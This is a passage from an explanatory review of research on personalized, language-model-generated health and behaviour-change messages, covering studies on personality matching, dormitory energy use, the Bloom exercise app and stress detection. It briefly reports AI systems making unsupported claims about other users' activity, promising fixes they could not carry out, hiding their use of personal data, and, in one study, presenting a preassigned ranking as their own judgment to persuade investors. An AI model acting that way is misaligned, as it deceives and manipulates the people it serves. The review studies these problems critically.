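| Language model with history | 2.74 | 2.57 |
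| Language model alone | 3.49 | 4.12 |
| Bandit plus language model | 3.84 | 4.02 |
| Random templates | 7.11 | 6.72 |
| Bandit with templates | 7.23 | 6.64 |

The language model alone lost about 0.6 places and the bandit with templates gained about 0.6. One participant had more trust in a system that learns than in "just normal AI" because the learning system had seen more of this kind of data. Hofer and colleagues conclude that the explanation raised people's expectations of messages from a system that sounded clever, while messages from a simpler one could look better than expected. Generated messages still kept a large lead over templates after the explanation.

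With nine people, shifts of this size are weak evidence. Each system's average ranks varied by two places or more between messages, and random templates gained almost 0.4 places although nothing about them sounds sophisticated. The averages in the table are also below 5.5, the average of any strict ranking of ten messages, so some participants must have ranked fewer messages or allowed ties. People may also have felt prompted to change their rankings because they ranked the same ten messages twice, the second time for an interviewer who had just explained the difference between them.

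Research on disclosing AI use in general gives mixed results. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, whether or not the disclosure was voluntary. But when Todasco and Cesare (*Know Your Author*, 2026) labelled a very short story as the work of a person or an AI for 254 readers, they found no reliable effect on ratings. Readers who viewed AI more favourably were more willing to recommend stories with the AI label.

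These findings may be consistent if people lose trust because they feel that a person took a shortcut. A colleague who sends an AI-written condolence note saves effort, and the reader loses out. A phone app has no such effort to save, and participants in the Toronto study already thought of it as a computer. They seemed interested in whether the system had learned anything about them. A health program that tells its users "this message takes into account your last five replies" should therefore expect them to check whether it does.

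### Longer messages and willing participants

Apart from the unanswered notes, message length is the most serious reason to doubt the one-point gap. The four templates run from 17 to 28 words, while the 12 generated messages that Song and colleagues publish run from 58 to 85, about three times as long. Song and colleagues acknowledge that length and detail may themselves make a message seem personal and raise its rating. A fairer test would let the psychologists write 65 words as well, or limit the language model to 25. The 25-word limit would also be closer to real use, because few people will read 65 words on a lock screen.

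Some of the generated messages referred to other people's activity, although the prompt contained no information about it. Ratings do not capture this problem. One social comparison message said that many others in the participant's group were enjoying the benefits of walking together, and another invited a participant to outpace their peers in stair walks. The social comparison template made the same kind of claim, but the language model added detail to it. Users should not have to learn how far to trust the program by asking for the figures and finding that there are none.

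The gap may also depend on the contrast between systems, since each participant saw both templates and tailored messages, sometimes on consecutive days. Someone who has just received a reply about their exam and their walk to campus is likely to find a stock sentence about heart health worse than they otherwise would. A trial that assigned each person to one kind of message for the whole month would measure how much this contrast affects the gap.

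The participants were easy to reach. They were young, mostly at university, and used to technology, and they chose the hour of contact themselves. The team paid them 36 Canadian dollars for 14 days and 57 for all 28. Marta did not choose a time when she would be free, and nobody pays her to answer. Of the 93 people who enrolled, 39 never completed a daily survey. The app sent a message only after a survey, so those 39 cannot have left because they disliked the messages, but they may have included the people with the least patience for daily questions. Only 28 of the 54 who took part finished the final questionnaire, and the nine interviewees came from those 28. People who had lost patience with the program were probably the least likely to complete the questionnaire or an interview.

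The outcome was a rating that participants gave moments after reading a message, when they had just spent a few minutes thinking about their day. Such ratings are quick to collect, and a bandit can learn from them the same day, but they can't replace measured activity. An early version of the team's plan, for a week-long trial with five people, listed daily step counts as an outcome. The four-week study reports none, and Song and colleagues recommend adding them or data from wearables next time.

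## Messages matched to personality: single messages and accumulated exposure

The Toronto team tailored messages to how a person felt that day. Personality changes much more slowly, so tailoring to it might work differently. Marta might not notice that any one message suits her personality, yet still come to like the program after weeks of such messages. Hofer and colleagues, from the Salzburg institute that took part in the Toronto study, looked for both kinds of effect in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (February 2026). They found no sign that personality data improved single messages. People who received a larger share of personality-matched messages seemed to rate all their messages more favourably, but the evidence for this is much weaker than it looks.

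### Five traits in a prompt

Psychologists commonly describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness to new experience, conscientiousness (being organised and reliable), extraversion, agreeableness (being warm and cooperative) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry). A short questionnaire gives a score from 1 to 5 on each trait.

Hofer and colleagues put these scores into the prompt (for example, extraversion 1, agreeableness 4, conscientiousness 4, neuroticism 3 and openness 3) and told the model to match its tone and phrasing to them. They expected conscientious people to prefer structured messages, open people exploratory ones and agreeable people warm ones. If Marta were very conscientious, she might get "Ten minutes round the block at 17:00, then tick it off" instead of "How about some fresh air after work?" (both messages are invented). Participants saw only the finished text.

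The 90 participants described themselves as sedentary and said they intended to be active in the coming weeks. Each recalled five moments from the past week and gave 20 details about every moment, such as location, mood, stress, weather and plans. For every moment, eight configurations of OpenAI's GPT-4o decided whether to send a message and, if so, wrote one. The configurations used four methods, each with and without personality data. The simplest method was a short prompt. The other three used feedback from 210 other people who had rated messages for imagined situations. One gave the model three random examples of this feedback and had it reason several times and take a majority vote. Another retrieved the three examples most similar to the participant's situation, and the last used a model fine-tuned on the examples.

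The models sent a message in 2,345 of 3,600 cases, about 26 per participant. Personality data made them slightly less likely to send one, so on average 48% of a participant's messages used it. The method affected sending far more than personality data did. The three elaborate methods included instructions to hold back when someone was busy, asleep or already active, and their odds of sending a message were less than a twentieth of the short prompt's.

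### Separating the message from the person

Participants rated only the messages that the models sent them, and the mix differed from person to person. A simple comparison of ratings for tailored and untailored messages is therefore misleading, as an invented example with Marta and a second user, Jonas, shows.

| | Marta | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored messages received | 8 of 20 (40%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
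| Average rating of tailored messages | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Average rating of untailored messages | 4.5 | 5.2 |

Across all 40 messages, the tailored ones average 4.91 and the untailored ones 4.80, although neither person rated tailored messages higher. The gap appears only because Jonas gives higher ratings and received more of the tailored messages.

Hofer and colleagues avoided this by giving the statistical model two numbers for each message. The first is the person's share of tailored messages, 0.40 for Marta and 0.55 for Jonas. The second is 1 for a tailored message or 0 for an untailored one, minus that share, so Marta's messages get 0.60 or −0.40. The HeartSteps algorithm uses a similar subtraction. The first number compares people, so it measures the exposure-level effect, which here is 0.7 points for 15 percentage points more tailoring. The second compares each person's messages with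 one another, so it measures the message-level effect, which is zero here.

The example also shows the weakness of an exposure-level effect. Eleven well-matched messages may have made Jonas like the program more, or he may rate everything highly.

### The ratings

In the real data, personality information had no detectable effect on message ratings for any of the 17 outcomes. Participants did not find the matched messages more personal. The messages not matched to personality already drew on 20 details of the person's situation, which may have left little for personality to add.

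The four methods did about equally well, so neither fine-tuning nor retrieval had a clear advantage over a short prompt. Participants found the short prompt's messages no less appropriate to send, even though that method almost always sent one. People are probably lenient about the timing of a message that never interrupted them.

The results were very different when Hofer and colleagues compared people with one another. The share of tailored messages a person received was associated with 14 of the 17 outcomes. People with a larger share rated their messages as more personal, appropriate and professional, and reported less anger, annoyance and fear. The model's predictions rose by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale between the lowest shares (40% to 44%) and the highest (52.5% to 57%).

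Hofer and colleagues interpret this through communication accommodation theory, which holds that people build rapport by speaking more like each other over repeated encounters. They use "relational infrastructure" to mean stable facts about a user, such as personality scores, that let a system keep a consistent manner with that person. They adopted the theory only after seeing the results and say their design cannot confirm it.

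### Why the exposure result is weak

The share of tailored messages ranged only from 40% to 57% across participants, or from about ten to fifteen of the 26 messages. The standard deviation was three percentage points, less than one message, so most participants received nearly the same number. One more tailored message seems unlikely to change someone's view of the sender when tailored messages were rated no better than the others. Participants also didn't experience a consistent manner, since about half of each person's messages were not matched to their personality.

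The share of tailored messages also covers the whole session, including messages the participant had not yet read when rating a given message. Rapport can only come from earlier messages, so researchers could look for it by testing whether the rating of the twentieth message depends on how many of the first 19 were tailored.

The shares depended on the models' decisions to send, which varied with the person and the situation, so they were not randomly assigned. Participants who were more agreeable or in a better mood had slightly larger shares (correlations of about 0.12). The analysis adjusted for personality but not for mood, though correlations this weak could explain only part of the result.

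Another possible explanation is that some people rate everything higher than others do. For 16 of the 17 outcomes, stable differences between people accounted for more than half of the variation in ratings. Each participant gave more than 500 ratings in one session, which would encourage habitual answers. If a few generous raters happened to receive larger shares, most of the outcomes would shift together, so the 14 associations are much weaker evidence than 14 independent findings would be. If the shares followed a bell curve, only six to eight people were at each end of the range.

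The statistics may have a more basic problem. Almost everyone's share was close to 48%, so the share could act in the model as a stand-in for the general level of the ratings. The coefficients, which give the change on the model's underlying scale if the share went from 0 to 100%, are consistent with this.

| Outcome | Average rating (1 to 7) | Coefficient for the share |
|---|---|---|
| Scared | 1.25 | −16.22 |
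| Sad | 1.36 | −10.68 |
| Angry | 1.53 | −8.02 |
| Annoyed | 1.84 | −4.26 |
| Generic | 2.52 | −8.28 |
| Happy | 4.05 | +2.99 |
| Effective | 4.72 | +4.09 |
| Professional | 5.19 | +5.66 |

Except for "generic", the coefficients rise steadily with the average rating. A real effect of personality matching probably wouldn't follow the averages so closely. The coefficients more likely reflect mostly that people found the messages fairly professional and not at all frightening. The raw averages for negative emotions also sometimes rose with the share, although the model predicted a fall. Hofer and colleagues used the raw shares because the model fitted poorly with standardized ones. Measuring each share as a difference from the average of all participants might show whether any association remains.

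Perceived empathy, the outcome closest to rapport, was not associated with the share. Hofer and colleagues did not measure trust, so the study can't show whether a consistent manner would protect a program from losing trust after a misstep.

A convincing test would send messages to people's phones for several weeks and randomly assign each person to have none, half or all of them tailored to their personality. Hofer and colleagues call for field studies with randomized exposure.

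### Five days with a model that knows the user

A larger experiment comes closer to testing whether the effect of tailoring accumulates. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots, and 992 of them completed five daily conversations about their relationships. One chatbot had no information about the person, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and the third received a profile from a long survey covering the Big Five, values, hobbies and life events.

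Participants noticed the personalization, but it added little or nothing to the effect of repeated contact on how they saw the chatbot. Ratings of closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session in all three groups, with no detectable difference in rate between them. Ratings of competence and usefulness also rose in all three groups.

After the first conversation, people in both personalized groups were slightly less inclined to take the chatbot's advice, though the gap narrowed over the following days. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a system that seems to know someone too early can feel presumptuous. But the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so its instructions on how to personalize may have caused the reaction.

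These were conversations of 15 to 20 minutes that participants had agreed to and were paid for. Marta's program interrupts her with one line, and repeated interruptions may tire people instead of bringing them closer. The experiment was designed to detect differences of at least 0.3 standard deviations, and the benefit of a well-matched tone may be smaller. Still, its randomized comparison over several days is better evidence about accumulated exposure than differences between people in a single session.

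### Tone, circumstances and persuasion

A health program tries to persuade, so the more serious question about personality data is whether using it changes what people do. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, compared two ways of using personal information. They had 240 people with investing experience rank three anonymized drug companies as investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, whatever the participant thought, and presented it as its own judgment.

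For half of the participants, the AI matched its style to their Big Five scores, so a very extraverted person got exclamation marks and emojis. People noticed the match, but it did not reliably change their decisions or their opinion of the AI. Independently of the style matching, the AI tied the same arguments to job, age, income, household and values for half of the participants. This raised the share of participants who changed their ranking, from 35.0% to 59.2%.

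Participants who got the arguments about their own lives said that the AI had influenced them more, but they did not rate it as more trustworthy, likeable or correct. A team that tracked only trust would have missed the persuasion. Conversely, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on charitable giving in which an AI's expressed personality and emotional language changed trust and empathy without consistently changing donations.

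Personal details do not always make a message more persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told 407 people about a fictional town whose experts recommended setting money aside against the risks of a flood barrier. An assistant then argued against the experts. It was most persuasive when its tone was neutral and it did not mention the participant's background. Explanations built around the participant's work or hobbies made it less persuasive, as did greetings, praise and emojis, but combining the two recovered most of the loss.

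One plausible reason for the difference is how the AI used personal details. In the investment study, it used a person's income or age to show why an argument mattered to them. In the flood study, it said it would explain things based on people's backgrounds and then offered analogies, which gave them no new reason to agree. Similarly, telling Marta "you have 15 minutes before your next meeting" gives her a reason to walk now, but comparing walking to accounting does not.

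Other research on tailored persuasion is just as divided. Yazan and colleagues cite a study with 77,000 participants in which personalization was ineffective, while *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one in which messages tailored to psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one study it reviewed explicitly personalized messages. Most experiments also use one-off messages, so very little of this evidence applies to a sender that writes every day for months.

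### Consent to a personality profile

Marta agreed to a program that encourages her to walk. It is less clear that she agreed to let it use her tendency to worry, even if she filled in the questionnaire. Hofer and colleagues ask what informed consent means when a style could shape people's opinions over many messages without their noticing. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the chatbots were instructed not to say that they had the survey or the summaries, and the researchers explained this to participants only at the end.

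Inferred profiles raise a harder problem because the person may not know a profile exists. A language model could estimate Marta's personality from notes like the ones the Toronto students wrote about their days. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) reports on personality-style profiles built from chats that people had not provided for psychological assessment. It warns that such profiles can be inaccurate and cautions against using them to target or manipulate anyone. Earlier research on advertising profiles, reviewed in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), found that people were often surprised by what companies had inferred about them. Some found the profiles useful and others creepy, depending partly on consent and on how much control they felt they had.

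A program could give users that control fairly easily. In Hofer and colleagues' study, the models had to return each message with a short note on how the traits had shaped its tone. An app could show Marta this note and let her correct her scores or switch off the matching.

Openness about personalization would not be enough to prevent undue influence, however, since the investors recognised it and changed their rankings anyway. Designers would also need to limit how the data is used. For example, they could use a score for worry to soften a walking suggestion, but never to help sell a subscription. The same limit should cover ordinary facts about work, income and family, which had a clearer effect on decisions than personality did. Teams have little reason to collect personality scores at all, since the scores did not improve single messages in Hofer and colleagues' study.

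## Two randomized trials of generated support: dormitory energy use and the Bloom app

Most of the evidence so far on generated messages is people's opinions of them. Raters preferred GPT-4's prompts to clinicians', and the Toronto students scored generated messages a point above templates, but neither study recorded whether anyone became more active. Two randomized trials recorded behaviour. In Beijing, students who received generated advice used about a fifth less electricity than students who received only a usage report. In a trial of Bloom, an exercise app, adding a language model produced no detectable gain in activity, though people seemed to view exercise more positively afterwards.

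### From a meter reading to a suggestion

*LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 233 students in dormitories at Tsinghua University, at most one per room. After a four-week baseline, a chatbot on the messaging app WeChat sent each student a weekly message for five weeks, from mid-December 2024 to mid-January 2025.

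The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. The text group received a link to a written report of their electricity and hot-water use, with recent trends and a comparison with similar students. The image group received the same report as a picture in the chat. The advice group received the picture plus text from a language model.

The software built that text in stages. It summarized the student's recent consumption, then updated a profile containing survey answers, living budget, earlier suggestions and any comments the student had made on them. One model searched for tips that fitted the profile in a library the team had compiled from 3,219 public documents. A second model, from OpenAI's o1 family, generated more suggestions, and the software kept those that looked most feasible and useful. Finally, the model placed each suggestion in an everyday scene and translated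 the likely saving into familiar terms. An invented example is "When you leave for the library after dinner, switch the desk heater off at the wall. Over a month, that might save as much as fifty laptop charges."

A researcher checked every suggestion against preset safety criteria before it went out, found no concerns and did not edit the text. The advice group had 78 students, so the researcher had to read at most 390 messages in five weeks. An electricity company with a million customers could not have a person check every message.

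### Electricity, hot water and five rounds

| | Text report | Image report | Image report plus generated advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity per room per day | 2.58 kWh | 2.53 kWh | 2.03 kWh |
| Electricity saved against baseline | 14.1% | 16.0% | 32.4% |
| Hot water per person per day | 34.7 litres | 32.1 litres | 31.1 litres |
| Hot water saved against baseline | 4.3% | 11.5% | 14.1% |

The advice group used 0.56 kWh less electricity per room per day than the text group (p = 0.014), or about 20 kWh less per room over the five weeks. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.0 kWh per day, so the true saving could be small. The picture alone made almost no difference. The image and advice groups saw the same report in the same format, so the 0.49 kWh difference between them is the effect of the added text.

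The hot-water result was weaker. The advice group used 3.6 litres a day less than the text group, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.087), and only one litre less than the image group. Li and colleagues suggest that switching off a light causes a student no discomfort, whereas a shorter shower is uncomfortable every time. If they are right, the hot-water result may be the better guide for an activity program, because a walk also takes effort every time.

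For electricity, the advice group's lead over the text group was 8.4 percentage points after the first round and 18.3 after the second, then stayed between 17.9 and 19.3. These are running averages from the start of the trial, so they would be slow to show a fading effect. They imply a lead of between 12 and 25 points in the fifth week alone, so the advice was probably still working then. The hot-water lead fell from 10.7 points after the first round to 4.8 after the second, then settled at about 7. That is below the 9.8 points reported for the whole period, so the estimate seems to depend on the method of calculation.

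We can learn little about habituation from the steady electricity result, because each student received only five messages, as many as a HeartSteps participant received in about two days.

The measurements came from meters and shower bills, but students looked them up on a university website and reported them to the chatbot each day. Fewer than 1% of the weekly electricity totals that the team could cross-check looked wrong. The team excluded students who had missing or invalid entries on more than 40% of days, leaving 169 for electricity and 166 for hot water. Losses were similar in all three groups, and the electricity result held up when the team allowed for selective drop-out.

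Daily reporting also made every student monitor their own consumption, and self-monitoring is itself a behaviour change technique. This may partly explain why electricity use fell by 14% even in the text group. The season could also have contributed, and there was no group without messages for comparison.

### Generated advice or any advice

The main weakness of the trial is that neither comparison group received any advice. Students in those groups were told how their consumption compared with that of similar students. A fixed list of ten good tips might have closed much of the gap. Testing this would have required a fourth group that received tips from the library without a language model selecting or rewriting them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their system with human advisers or rule-based programs, and that they cannot tell which part of the message worked.

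In one goal-setting experiment, a chatbot's apparent benefit depended on the comparison group. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people who used an AI chatbot reported more progress after two weeks than people who received no support (3.45 against 3.02). But people who filled in a written questionnaire with similar reflective content scored 3.34, too close to the chatbot group's score to tell the two apart.

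The dormitory messages were also not just-in-time. They arrived on a weekly schedule regardless of what the student was doing, and the system never withheld one. A message could advise a student to switch off the heater when going out, but the system could not detect a heater running in an empty room. The trial therefore supports generated content but did not test just-in-time delivery.

The approach cost about US$8 per student in model use, not counting the researcher's time, and saved about US$2 in utility bills. Prices for running language models have fallen quickly since then, so the model cost would now be lower.

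### Bloom with and without its language model

Jörke, Genç and colleagues (2026), in *Bloom*, used a stronger comparison. They built an iPhone app around Beebo, a cartoon bee that runs on GPT-4o. Beebo follows Active Choices, an established Stanford counselling program usually delivered by telephone. In the first conversation, it asks about the user's reasons for exercising, past attempts and likely obstacles, then proposes a plan for the week. It checks in weekly and answers questions at any time. A garden on the phone's lock screen grows as the user completes the plan.

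The app sends a notification every morning, every evening and 15 minutes after each planned activity. If Marta planned four walks a week, she would receive 18 notifications a week, or 72 over the four-week study. Their content depends on her plan and on whether she has done the activity. After a missed walk, for example, the app offers to reschedule it. The app sends messages even on rest days, whereas Marta's original program sometimes sent nothing.

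The team randomly assigned 54 adults to this app (26 people) or to a version without a language model (28). The second version kept the garden, the weekly plan and the notification schedule, but it used template notifications and a menu for planning. It also asked the same questions about goals but did not use the answers. The comparison therefore shows what the language model added to an already capable app.

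Participants were 43 years old on average, mostly inactive, and had worn an Apple Watch for at least three months, which gave the team a baseline. Both groups became more active, by an average of 1,680 steps a day. Some of that rise may have come from joining a paid study, or from the season, since the baseline began in late winter and the study ran in May and June.

| | With the language model | Without it |
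|---|---|---|
| Reached 150 minutes of activity a week, before → during | 31% → 74% | 41% → 71% |
| Change in belief that one's activity is beneficial (5-point scale) | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Change in satisfaction with one's activity (5-point scale) | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| Change in enjoyment of activity (5-point scale) | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Change in confidence in one's ability to exercise | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Time in the app on day 28 | 146 seconds | 12 seconds |

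The language model did not produce more activity. Its users gained an estimated 692 fewer steps a day than the other group, with a standard error of 432, so the difference may be chance. But their activity seemed to hold up better than the other group's, by 229 steps a day each week (standard error 137). If the 692-step gap describes the first week, the two groups would have been about level by the fourth. Only a longer trial could show whether the language model's users would then have moved ahead. Jörke and colleagues say the study was too small to detect modest differences between the groups and that they designed it mainly to learn how people use such an app.

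Users of the language model version spent 5.6 times as long in the app, partly because they were chatting but also because they spent longer on every screen. Judged by engagement, that version was clearly better, but the watch data showed no advantage.

### A change of mind about exercise

Jörke and colleagues think the coach changed attitudes that lead to lasting habits. In interviews, its users described new ways of thinking about activity in more detail than the other group. One had come to see digging in the garden as exercise, and another had stopped treating a missed day as a failure. Users credited Beebo's gentle tone, but they said the main things that kept them going were the app's plan, garden and notifications, which both groups had.

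The survey evidence for a change in attitudes is weak. The team ran no significance tests on it because they had collected many measures without firm predictions. If individual changes had a standard deviation of about one point, a gap of 0.4 between groups of this size would be about 1.5 standard errors, which happens by chance fairly often. People who have spent a month with a friendly coach may also answer favourably to please its makers. Still, the gaps mostly favoured the language model, and the interviews offer a plausible reason.

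Users without the language model called the notifications reminders, while those with it often thought of them as coming from Beebo. One recalled, "He's asking me, how did my strength and exercise go?" Some people came to see a notification as an invitation to a short daily chat.

Others found the messages repetitive, although the prompt included the last ten notifications and an instruction to vary them. Giving a model its earlier messages, which the GPT-4 experiment with invented heart patients had not tried, therefore does not guarantee variety. Some users also thought Beebo was too soft, and one said that it "kind of was talking me out of doing the work".

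Beebo also made promises it couldn't keep, as the planning coach PITCH had. When an edit to a plan failed, it sometimes told the user it would fix the problem later, which it had no way to do. The app's usability ratings fell by 11.6 points out of 100 over the study, compared with 4.7 points for the version without a language model.

### Bloom's safety filters

Before the trial, Jörke and colleagues interviewed four specialists, including a former health coach and a doctoral student in clinical psychology, about what could go wrong. They settled on five kinds of harm: injury or overexertion, body image and eating disorders, mental health, motivation based on guilt, and inaccurate or out-of-scope advice. A language model checks Beebo's draft reply for each kind of harm, using a separate prompt each time. If any check flags the draft, a language model rewrites it using another prompt before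 the user sees it.

The team tested the filters on 100 exchanges written by ten outside researchers. After the team corrected seven labels, the filters caught 97% of the harmful replies, and 90% of the replies they flagged were harmful. That works out to wrongly flagging about one in seven safe replies, which matters more in real use because harmful replies are much rarer there than in the test, where they made up about half. If one real reply in 100 were harmful, the filters would flag about 150 of every 1,000, and only about ten of those would be harmful. Ordinary chat is probably easier to classify than the test exchanges, so there should be fewer false alarms than this. Users still noticed the caution, and one complained that any mention of feeling unwell led to advice to see a doctor.

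Only 0.18% of the harmful test replies still counted as harmful after rewriting. The same filters made that judgment, so any harm they could not recognise would count as fixed. The benchmark consists of replies to user messages, so it doesn't test unprompted notifications, such as a cheerful reminder to exercise sent to someone who is injured. Jörke and colleagues describe the result as reducing risk, not eliminating it.

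### Testing empathy on its own

Bloom's users praised its tone, but the trial could not separate the effect of tone from the effects of planning, advice and conversation. Li, Liang and colleagues, in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, tried to separate them by comparing three versions of a WhatsApp activity coach, all running on GPT-4o. They told one version not to show empathy and let the second respond in the model's usual manner. The third looked for cues such as "I could have done better" and chose its style of response according to how often health professionals had used each style in an earlier study. A text message reminded participants every 48 hours to start a conversation, and each participant switched versions every week for six weeks.

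Of the 33 people who started, the researchers could analyse only 13. Their self-reported daily steps rose by about 69 with each day in the study, whichever version they were using. Average daily steps were 4,741 with the unempathetic version, 5,217 with the standard one and 4,885 with the most empathetic, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The unempathetic version scored at least as well as the other two on most measures of engagement.

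Two results favoured empathy. Over six weeks, participants' intention to follow the coach's advice and their confidence that they could changed more favourably with the most empathetic version than with the unempathetic one, by about half a point on a five-point scale. Both differences were barely significant (p = 0.031 and 0.047), and the study made many comparisons. Intention fell among users of the unempathetic version, so empathy may only have slowed a decline.

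Participants rated the most empathetic version slightly more sincere and reliable, though again the differences could be chance. Of the 18 people who dropped out, nine had last talked to the unempathetic version, six to the standard version and three to the most empathetic. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five.

Many participants did not notice that the tone had changed. The researchers had another language model score the conversations. The unempathetic version scored clearly lower than the other two, which did not differ reliably from each other. The elaborate method seems to have added little to GPT-4o's ordinary politeness.

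Warmth can also distort feedback. The coach offered short stress-relief exercises and used participants' ratings to choose later ones. One participant was at first reluctant to give a bad rating, "afraid that the bot would be mad at me". If users withhold bad ratings, a program that learns from ratings would keep recommending exercises they dislike.

### Larger trials with step counts

The review *Large language models for promoting physical activity* found that only three of 13 studies measured activity objectively. One was the Bloom trial. In another, with 66 adults, a humorous chatbot raised step counts above those of a control group, while a version without the humour did not. This single small trial is some evidence that style can change behaviour.

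The third trial was much larger and longer. For six months, 280 young adults in Switzerland had a human exercise partner, one of two partners simulated by a language model, or no partner. Participants with simulated partners did not take more steps than those with no partner, and those with human partners took more steps than those whose simulated partner had a cyborg avatar. Yet participants reported a stronger working relationship with the simulated partners than with the human ones, since the simulated partners were always available and never judged them. The trial lost 54% of its participants, so even the step results should be treated with caution.

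A further trial is under way in My Heart Counts, a heart-health research app. According to Stanford University's *AI coach rewrites the rules of cardiovascular research* (2026), participants receive generated messages matched to their readiness to exercise for one week and generic step reminders for another, in random order, while their phones count their steps. Counting steps is a better measure than asking people which message they prefer. But the comparison is again with generic reminders, so if the generated messages work better, the reason could be that they are matched to readiness, which a few templates could also do. Any new prompt is also likely to work best in its first week, as the fading response to HeartSteps suggests.

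## Choosing the moment from phone and wearable data: PULSE and MEM-STRESS

Bloom and the Beijing chatbot sent messages on a schedule and did not try to detect when someone needed help. A program that tries to detect this has to judge both need (whether the person wants support now) and receptivity. No sensor measures either directly, so the program infers them from signals such as heart rate, sleep, movement and phone use. A fast heart rate, for example, may come from stress or from climbing stairs.

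### A good detector that sends mostly unneeded messages

Suppose Marta's program also checks for stress ten times a day and offers a breathing exercise when it detects any. Over 30 days it makes 300 checks, and at 15 of them (5%) she is stressed and would welcome the exercise. The detector catches 80% of those moments and wrongly flags 20% of the others.

| | Marta wants help | Marta doesn't want help | Total |
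|---|---|---|---|
| Program sends a message | 12 | 57 | 69 |
| Program stays silent | 3 | 228 | 231 |
| Total | 15 | 285 | 300 |

Marta wanted only 12 of the 69 messages, or 17%. The system messaged her at 80% of the 15 moments when she wanted help, but also at 20% of the 285 moments when she didn't, which added 57 unwanted messages. If she was free at only half of the moments when she wanted help, six messages reached her when she both wanted the exercise and could do it.

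In the earlier example of Horvitz's rule, a message was worth sending only if the chance that Marta would welcome it was above 23%. The chance is lower than that for this detector's alarms, even before we count the harm that a badly timed message does to her trust. A stricter setting might catch only half of the 15 moments when she needed help and wrongly flag 5% of the others. The program would then send about 22 messages, a third of them wanted.

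A small study found a similar proportion with real sensors. In *Wearable Meets LLM for Stress Management* (Neupane, Dongre and colleagues, 2025), two researchers spent 22 days responding to events that a wearable had detected and using chatbots to ask for help with them. Most of the events were meaningful, but only one in five warranted an intervention. Two researchers studying themselves can't establish a general rate, but their experience shows that a detector can correctly identify a physiological event and still be a poor guide to when someone wants a message.

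### Sensor-triggered prompts at work

Howe, Morshed and colleagues (2022), in *Design of Digital Workplace Stress-Reduction Intervention Systems*, tested sensor triggers with 86 people over four weeks. Some participants scheduled their own short stress-reduction exercises, while others got a prompt when the system estimated that their stress was high. The second group completed significantly more exercises, but their stress did not fall significantly more, either right after an exercise or over the whole study. They felt the prompts held them accountable, but they wanted some say over the timing.

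Suh, Howe and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Tailoring Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention Systems for Workplace Stress Reduction*, looked more closely at the 43 people who had the sensor-triggered prompts. Software on their work computers calculated a stress score by averaging five numbers between 0 and 1 for emails received, meetings that day, how much of the day had passed, heart rate, and how much the person frowned or smiled on webcam. The system also asked them to rate their stress five times a day. After the first week, it compared both measures with the person's own average from that week. It sent at most four prompts a day, at least two hours apart.

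Participants completed an exercise after 563 of the 1,585 prompts (36%). Just before these exercises, they rated their stress at 2.14 out of 5 on average, and the exercises lowered it by 0.29. Many of them had little stress to relieve, which may be why completing more exercises did not bring more relief. However, the most stressed people may have been the ones who ignored the prompts.

The score itself probably contributed. One of its five parts rises from 0 to 1 during the day, so the score climbs by 0.2 between morning and evening however the person feels. Meetings also raise the score, so this measure of need pushed prompts towards days when people had less time for them. Each meeting in the half hour around a prompt cut the odds of completing the exercise by 38%, which would lower a one-in-three chance of success to 24%.

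Prompts that participants had postponed did better, with 77% higher odds, which would raise the same one-in-three chance to 47%. Choosing a time probably helped, but people who postpone an exercise are also more interested in doing it.

The participants worked for a large technology company. The system combined their facial expressions with records of their email and meetings. Their own computers processed the video, and the researchers removed identifying details before the analysis. Employees whose company bought such a system would want firmer guarantees, because managers could misuse estimates of who is under strain.

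### Answering a prompt and acting on it

In the study *Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions*, an app prompted 70 students at an Indian university every hour from morning to evening for two weeks. They answered 8,162 prompts and missed 2,525. After each answer, the app suggested a short activity, such as neck rolls or texting a loved one, and asked whether the student would do it now. The student could choose yes, no, or "Yes, but not feasible right now".

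Students answered about 85% of prompts when their phone was unlocked and about 83% when they were walking. They answered least often near the sports grounds, probably because they had put their phones away, but those who did answer there were the most willing to do the activity. Students who described themselves as relaxing were the least willing. A program that learns only from whether people respond could therefore favour moments when they are less willing to do the activity.

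The comparison between situations is rough because the app offered different activities in each. It left out activities that an earlier group of students had judged impractical in that situation, so a student who was relaxing could be offered any of the 16, including journal writing, while a student who was running had a much shorter list. The students also reported only whether they were willing to do an activity, and nobody checked whether they did it.

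### PULSE: a language model that investigates

In *PULSE*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2026) let a language model choose which phone data to examine before it estimated someone's state. They used records from an earlier study of cancer survivors, who have high rates of depression and anxiety. Participants answered three surveys a day for five weeks while an app collected sensor data. The surveys asked whether they wanted to change how they were feeling and whether they were available for support, which correspond roughly to need and receptivity. Participants also wrote a few words about what was affecting their mood.

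Those diary entries are informative, but in some studies people's mood predicted whether they would skip the next survey. A program that depends on the diary may therefore have no current entry when someone most needs help. Wang and colleagues call this the "diary paradox", and they tested the model with and without the latest entry.

The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had eight tools. Two gave an overview of the day, as a summary or a timeline. Two gave more detail, either totals from one sensor or single events such as unlocking the phone. One compared a measurement with what was normal for that person. Two searched the person's past for earlier survey answers or similar days. The last found similar cases among 349 other participants and showed what they had reported. Ordinary code did the counting because language models are unreliable at arithmetic on tables of data.

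Take an invented participant, Ruth, who writes "Long day, glad to be home" at seven in the evening. A run might go like this:

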